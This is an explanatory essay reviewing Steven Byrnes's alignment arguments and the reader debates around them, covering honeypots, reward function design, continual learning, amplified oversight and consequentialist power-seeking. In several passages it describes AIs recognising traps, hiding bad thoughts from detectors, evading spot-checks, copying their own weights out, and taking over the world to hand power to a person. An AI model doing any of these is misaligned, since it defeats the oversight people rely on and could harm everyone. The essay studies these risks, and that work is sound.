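Traps, or "honeypots", are a more direct approach. Developers give the AI a fake chance to escape or cheat, and penalise it for taking the bait. Byrnes compares this to a prisoner who tries to escape several times and is harshly punished each time. Then one day there is a riot, the guards are dead, the door is open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. The prisoner gets on the bus, because punishment taught him which attempts fail but didn't remove his wish to escape.

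The prisoner is an imperfect comparison because his wish for freedom came from drives he had before anyone punished him, while an AI's wants would come from the same training that contains the traps. The comparison holds only if the AI has already learned that breaking rules is sometimes rewarded, which Byrnes thinks imperfect supervision guarantees. He still recommends traps as a check on whether an AI is safe. He leaves open whether fear of traps could restrain an AI that wants to escape, though he expects very powerful AIs to recognise them.

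### A short code for kindness

Byrnes's hope starts from a disagreement with Yudkowsky about how closely AI development will resemble evolution. Natural selection shaped human desires in two steps. Over many generations it produced innate drives such as hunger and lust, and these drives then shape what each person comes to want over a lifetime. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting the same two steps in AI. Byrnes expects programmers to write the innate drives directly, which leaves only the second step. He thinks one step is probably better than two, or at least different, but it is an advantage only if somebody knows which drives to write.

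Byrnes uses the human genome as a model. He guesses that it builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code. He believes this code is not behaviorist, because it responds to what a person is thinking. For example, if you realise an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, you feel the reward then, though nothing around you has changed.

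*Reward Function Design* explains how such a reward could work, using the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is hiding nearby. If the penalty came only from seeing the spider, closing your eyes would make you feel better, and you would learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a small learned predictor that feeds into the reward function. The predictor learns from real spiders and then also responds to thoughts that resemble seeing one, so believing that a spider is hiding nearby produces a real penalty.

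Byrnes thinks compassion works similarly. Crude innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch. While they are active, a predictor learns which patterns of thought accompany another person's presence and feelings. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps making predictions. This is why we can feel sorry for a distant friend, and why we don't gradually learn that we can betray absent friends without feeling bad.

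Byrnes tests the idea with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him a button that will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he can never meet, and in return will protect 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, until the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, although no one would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering hurts him as directly as stubbing a toe. An AGI with a behaviorist reward would get no penalty for pressing the button.

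A reward based on the AI's thoughts can be gamed too. People often avoid thinking about suffering they don't want to feel bad about. Penalizing an AI for bad thoughts might teach it to have them in a form the detector misses, as the Google run suggests for written reasoning. Byrnes's answer, as far as he has one, is the predictor that stops learning, which limits how closely the AI's desires come to fit the reward function, including its errors. But he says stopping too early causes other problems, because the result then depends on the order of the AI's experiences and on how it extends old concepts to new situations. In February 2026 he published a defence of using interpretability during training, which he described in the title as "highly contingent".

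A commenter under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* raised the broader concern that a capable system that heavily optimises any single number will push it to extremes. On this view, reward design can be only one part of a solution, alongside pretraining, interpretability and limits on what the AI can do. Byrnes lists the possibility that no suitable reward function exists, and says this would also be worth knowing.

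Others have proposed making an AI cautious instead of kind. One commenter under *Reward Function Design* suggested shaping its preferences with the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets its dislike of risk. The value can never exceed 1. With α at 1, a certain payment of 2 is worth about 0.86, so the AI would prefer it to an 80% chance of owning everything and a 20% chance of nothing. The commenter acknowledged that the scheme still needs empirical tests. It would also have to keep working against an AI almost certain to win, and developers would have to train the AI to have exactly this attitude to risk.

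In a reply to a related proposal, Byrnes distinguished describing a good motive from writing a reward function. A description can just mention "a human" or "a shutdown switch", but code has to find whatever represents them inside a world model that the AI has learned from scratch. The mathematics usually omits that step.

The research is at an early stage. Byrnes has concepts he finds useful and hypotheses about the brain circuits involved, but he says the hypotheses need experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring. He complains that a 300-page RL textbook typically spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that AI-minded neuroscientists similarly neglect the brain's reward function. Even a good design would have settings that researchers could find only by experiment, because human drives vary in strength and cause serious trouble at either extreme. Tests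 also can't fully reproduce real-world conditions, so an AI that passed might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people.

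## An AI that keeps learning: who can check it, and do good motives last?

A good reward function would not be enough to align a brain-like AGI, because the AGI would go on learning while it worked, and any decent motives it started with would have to last through everything it learned afterwards. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy and an organisation for a new company. Each of its decisions now depends on knowledge from those months that nobody else has.

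Byrnes models this kind of learning on evolution. Mutation generates variants, selection keeps the ones that work, and later variants build on the survivors. Scientists similarly propose ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and use those to reach new ones. Byrnes calls this last step open-ended accumulation. An AI that could do all three could go as far beyond present human knowledge as we have gone beyond the ancient Egyptians. When he wrote the post, he thought no public LLM did all three to any significant degree. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, whereas an LLM can reject a bad idea during a conversation but its weights stay the same.

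An AI that did all three would change as it ran. It would think of plans it had never considered, and it might come to divide the world into different concepts. Writers on AI risk call the resulting danger the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities grow quickly but its alignment doesn't keep up. Byrnes concludes that even an AGI with good intentions today would be a different AGI after running for a while.

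### Who checks the startup?

One popular answer is "amplified oversight", in which weaker but trusted AIs test and supervise a stronger AI that nobody trusts yet. Byrnes imagines a trusted level-6 AI checking the startup's level-7 AI, and raises three objections to this approach.

Byrnes doesn't know where the trusted AI would come from. He considers LLMs basically fine but not competent enough to make a huge difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. His judgment of LLMs' competence has held up poorly, because they have since proved famous open conjectures. But if heavy RL produced those abilities, he would trust the newer models less.

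Supervising could also change the supervisor's motives. To judge what the level-7 AI is doing, the level-6 AI has to learn the same new concepts and options that may have changed the stronger AI's motives. Byrnes would therefore trust the supervisor less the longer it worked. A commenter under a later post on continual learning suggested, however, that an overseer that learns alongside the AI might stop it from exploiting the overseer's fixed blind spots. Both could be right, because the same learning could have both effects.

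Byrnes's last objection is to the usual hope that a team of level-6 AIs, given plenty of time, could spot-check 0.1% of the stronger AI's decisions. A decision in month six depends on everything the AI learned in the first five months, so it is nearly impossible to judge in isolation. Byrnes thinks that checking even 0.1% of the decisions would be hardly any easier than redoing the whole project up to that point.

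Even a perfect inspector would have trouble catching rare offences. At a checking rate of 0.1%, the startup's AI would have to commit about 700 offences before the inspector had an even chance of seeing one, and a treacherous turn needs only one. But a supervisor can recognise some offences without knowing anything about the business, such as an AI copying its own weights to an outside server. Byrnes's objection is therefore weaker when the supervisor only has to notice a forbidden act than when it must judge whether a decision is wise or honest.

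### The sealed box

LLMs may never learn in this way, and then the problem would apply only to some later kind of AI. Under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes tests this with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would invent new sciences and technologies, as people have since 30,000 BC, and he thinks that LLMs as we know them could not.

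The LLMs might keep their discoveries in writing in enormous context windows, which hold the text that a model reads before each output. A commenter asked whether clever adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent anything if they had good enough notes. Byrnes answered with a hypothetical long line of people living a century before anyone invented linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Each person works for one hour and leaves notes for the next. He argued that nobody would get far enough to add to the notes, however good they became, because the subject's concepts make sense only in terms of one another and take far longer than an hour to absorb.

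The example is persuasive about people, but applying it to LLMs still rests on intuition. Byrnes has proposed testing this directly by training a model on text without any linear algebra, putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and seeing whether it can extend the subject. He predicts that the model would fail, but he said when he proposed the test that nobody had run it.

Otherwise the box needs a way to update the LLMs' weights and a rule for deciding which ideas to use in those updates. Even rare errors would accumulate. If each new idea depended on the one before and had a 99% chance of being sound, a chain of 100 ideas would be sound throughout only 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time. Byrnes therefore thinks the rule would have to select ideas by their results, and that this would weaken the decency the models had learned.

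This argument is weakest for pure mathematics. A proof checker can reject invalid proofs regardless of how anyone uses the theorems, so an AI that did only mathematics might avoid compounding its errors without learning to pursue outcomes in the world. But there is no equivalent checker for running a company or founding a new science, and even in mathematics something has to decide which problems are worth the effort.

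### Learning how to learn

Byrnes argued in 2026 that an LLM cannot learn how to keep learning by imitating people, even though people learn throughout their lives. He imagines an RL program that starts out playing the video game Breakout at random and improves over a million steps, while a second system learns to imitate it. He says the imitator, left to itself, would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played better than any play it was trained on. The RL program improved because its weights changed millions of times. The imitator's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to reproduce all those changes in the temporary activity inside its network. The only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, and a system that does that is running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

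Byrnes makes the same point about a student called Joe. An LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it hasn't learned how Joe gets from one to the other, at least not in a way that would help it create a field nobody has written about.

Several readers thought Byrnes had ruled out too much. An LLM can write down intermediate conclusions and reread them, which allows much longer reasoning than a single pass through the network. Byrnes replied that the model reads its notes afresh on each pass, like a textbook about concepts its weights don't contain. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that imitation can transfer a simple learning rule, but inventing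 a science would take far more learning than 50 extra steps.

The most important reply accepts much of Byrnes's argument. The critic who made it agreed that learning inside the context window would not be enough, but now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) or training a model on its own reasoning will be. The critic had noticed that expecting otherwise led to worse predictions about AI. If this is right, Byrnes is wrong about what LLMs can achieve, but his safety argument still holds, because developers still have to choose what the fine-tuning rewards.

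### Where continual learning stood in late 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Research published that year suggests that the field is moving quickly but has not solved the problem. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observed in July, in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, that researchers mostly treated continual learning as managing the context window. Hernández-Lobato (2026) still described a conventional model's weights as frozen after training in September, in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*. A user's corrections go into the prompt, and the model loses them when the request ends. Hernández-Lobato proposed a second, compact network that turns such corrections into temporary changes to the main model's weights.

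Many methods now store new knowledge in a model's parameters or in small add-ons to them. A survey by Song (2026), *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, lists safety and interference between memories among the open problems. Companies have also begun to train models on live use. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has updated its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

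In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues went further with *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). They gave a model a damaged copy of itself to repair, and it had to find which of 27 billion parameters to change. Larger models did better. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, thought the paper might one day count as a major turning point. The result makes it harder to regard frozen weights as a permanent feature of LLMs. But a repair restores an ability the model used to have, whereas the models in the sealed box would have to decide for centuries which new ideas are worth adding to their weights.

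### Keeping a good character

Developers would not have to stand by while an LLM's character faded. The commenter who proposed continuing character training had an answer to the worry about dilution. Suppose pretraining supplied P units of training and later learning has supplied N. Pretraining's share of the total is then

P / (P + N)

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. But if developers devote a tenth of all later training to good character, that tenth stays a tenth however long the model learns.

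Byrnes found the idea interesting but doubts that the training would keep working. Character training has a model act on a description such as "I will be honest". He thinks this works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone on the internet had lied immediately after promising honesty, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model's weights drift from what it learned from human text, the less reason there is to expect it to behave as it promises. Developers could instead use a fixed judge, but strong training would then teach the model to fool the judge, and weak training would eventually fail to correct the model's drift.

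Neither side has measured the drift. With daily retraining, each correction would start from a model that was still mostly decent, so the practical question is whether small daily corrections can keep up with the drift.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, takes up the same problem for LLMs. They are cautiously optimistic about character training and suggest giving an AI a little of it each day before it resumes work. But they also describe several ways its values could change between sessions. A job can teach bad habits, as when people who bill by the hour become less honest about how they spend their time. An AI that reflects on conflicting goals might settle on one simple principle that overrides the rest, as some people have moved from ordinary morality to utilitarianism. And if many copies share one memory, a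 change in one could spread to the others.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the series' post on these risks, adds that safety measures currently have the advantage of coming last. Developers train a model, correct it, test it and then release it, so the released model is the one they tested. A model that learns during deployment keeps changing after the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, warns that a model that can forget old skills could also forget its safety training, because both are stored in the same weights.

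Subramani and colleagues are much less worried about AIs that store what they learn as readable text and can't drift far from the version that passed the tests. They think such AIs might be good enough for most office work. For the hardest research, they take Byrnes's argument seriously and accept that unlimited changes to the weights may be necessary. They find it plausible that companies would keep AIs with unlimited weight changes mostly in-house if neither open-source competitors nor regulators pushed for wider release, but they are unsure how likely this is.

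### Ending up with power and keeping it

Whether good motives last may also depend on what kind they are. Byrnes calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after the action is over, especially long after. Such preferences make an AI effective, because it keeps working towards the outcome, but also dangerous, because money, control and protection from being switched off help with almost any distant goal. He expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences but thinks it could have other kinds as well.

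Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants a certain person to have power. If it wants the person to end up with power, its best plan might be to lock them somewhere safe, take over the world and hand it to them later. But locking them up would take away their power in the meantime, so this plan fails if the AI wants them to have power continuously. An AI with that goal would presumably be "corrigible", meaning that it would let the person correct it.

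Written as formulas, with p(t) for the person's power at time t on a scale from 0 to 1, the two preferences are

U(end) = p(T)  and  U(keep) = the lowest value of p(t) from now until T

where T is the end of the period. Suppose the prison plan gives the person no power for ten years and then full power, while an obedient AI leaves them at 0.9 throughout. The first preference scores the prison plan at 1 and obedience at 0.9. The second scores them at 0 and 0.9. Byrnes offers this only as a toy example. An AI with the second preference might, for instance, stop the person from ever retiring.

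### Would the other motives survive?

Some people expect any superintelligence to become a pure consequentialist, with no preferences except about distant outcomes. Byrnes considers three possible reasons.

According to the external competition argument, pure consequentialist AIs will beat AIs that have scruples. Byrnes expects a single AI to get far enough ahead to prevent rivals, and he thinks it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann had ordinary human motives, yet Byrnes is confident that an AI equal to a million fast, telepathic copies of him could stop anyone from building another such AI. This reply depends on Byrnes's forecast of a sudden leap. If many AIs developed gradually side by side, the competition would last longer and the argument would be stronger.

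The internal competition argument is that, as a single AI reflects, its long-term goals gradually displace its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated. He objects to treating "optimisation pressure" as an outside force, since an AI optimises only what it wants to optimise. He also rejects the idea that an AI would resent its rules and look for loopholes, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies all their intelligence to being one.

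Byrnes takes most seriously the argument that training favours whatever earns the most reward, which in the limit is an AI that pursues only reward. He considers this a real danger with behaviorist rewards, but hopes that rewards which respond to an AI's thoughts could avoid it. An AI that keeps learning would remain under this pressure, so his answer depends on a kind of reward function that nobody has yet written.

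Jeremy Gillen, who had commented on drafts of the post, thought the internal argument had a stronger version. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same, because the successor will help bring that about. An AI that only objects to committing murder itself has no such reason to pass on the objection, so its successor would share it only if some additional mechanism passed it on. Gillen compared this kind of preference to disgust at picking up insects, which need not stop you from finding or building someone else to do it.

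Greenblatt replied that integrity is a better comparison than disgust. If developers asked an AI that truly valued honesty and loyalty to build a successor with the same values, and to warn them if it wouldn't do the job properly, he expected it to do as they asked or at least admit that it wouldn't. Gillen agreed that those assumptions would be enough, but said nobody knows how to build an AI that keeps meeting them as it becomes more intelligent and has more options. Greenblatt thought developers could test whether the assumptions held as long as the AI wasn't scheming, though he still considered the risk of catastrophe substantial.

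The exchange applies to learning as well as to building new AIs because, as one participant pointed out, your future self is also a successor. Byrnes suggested that a preference for the world to continuously keep some property would survive the handover, because it doesn't matter who acts on it. Gillen agreed that it would survive but would still call it consequentialist, so their disagreement is partly about words. The remaining question is whether an AI can hold a value about its own conduct firmly enough to protect that value from its own later learning. People who give up their principles as they gain power are a discouraging precedent.

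Byrnes presented pure consequentialism as Yudkowsky's default expectation, and readers disputed this. Gillen said that nobody he knew of thought a rational agent could care only about the distant future. Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky means preferences over whole histories of the world. Byrnes was not persuaded, but he added a caveat to the post that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

### How narrow is the target?

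If an AI can keep mixed motives, more outcomes count as success. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as thinking that a superintelligence must have almost exactly the right values, because it will shape the whole future according to them. Byrnes thinks the AI could instead give humanity time to decide what it wants, in a "Long Reflection", and accept the result. It could also gain power and hand it to a person or an institution, which he admits might lead to a permanent dictatorship, but perhaps not to extinction. He also doubts that "the goodness of the future" is a well-defined quantity, so he sees no exact target that an AI has to hit.

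Handing over power is an awkward example, though, because an AI that cares only about the eventual handover has the motive that led to the prison plan. It would also have to care how it treats people in the meantime. A commenter raised a related objection that even if such preferences are possible, they might be so complicated when written out in full that an AI would be unlikely to learn them.

Another reader thought Byrnes was neglecting the question of which goal to give the AI, and wanted historians, philosophers, artists and the public to help choose it. Byrnes agreed that it would be good to work on this in parallel. But he expects technical limits to leave few goals to choose from, and he said that nobody currently knows how to install any goal safely.
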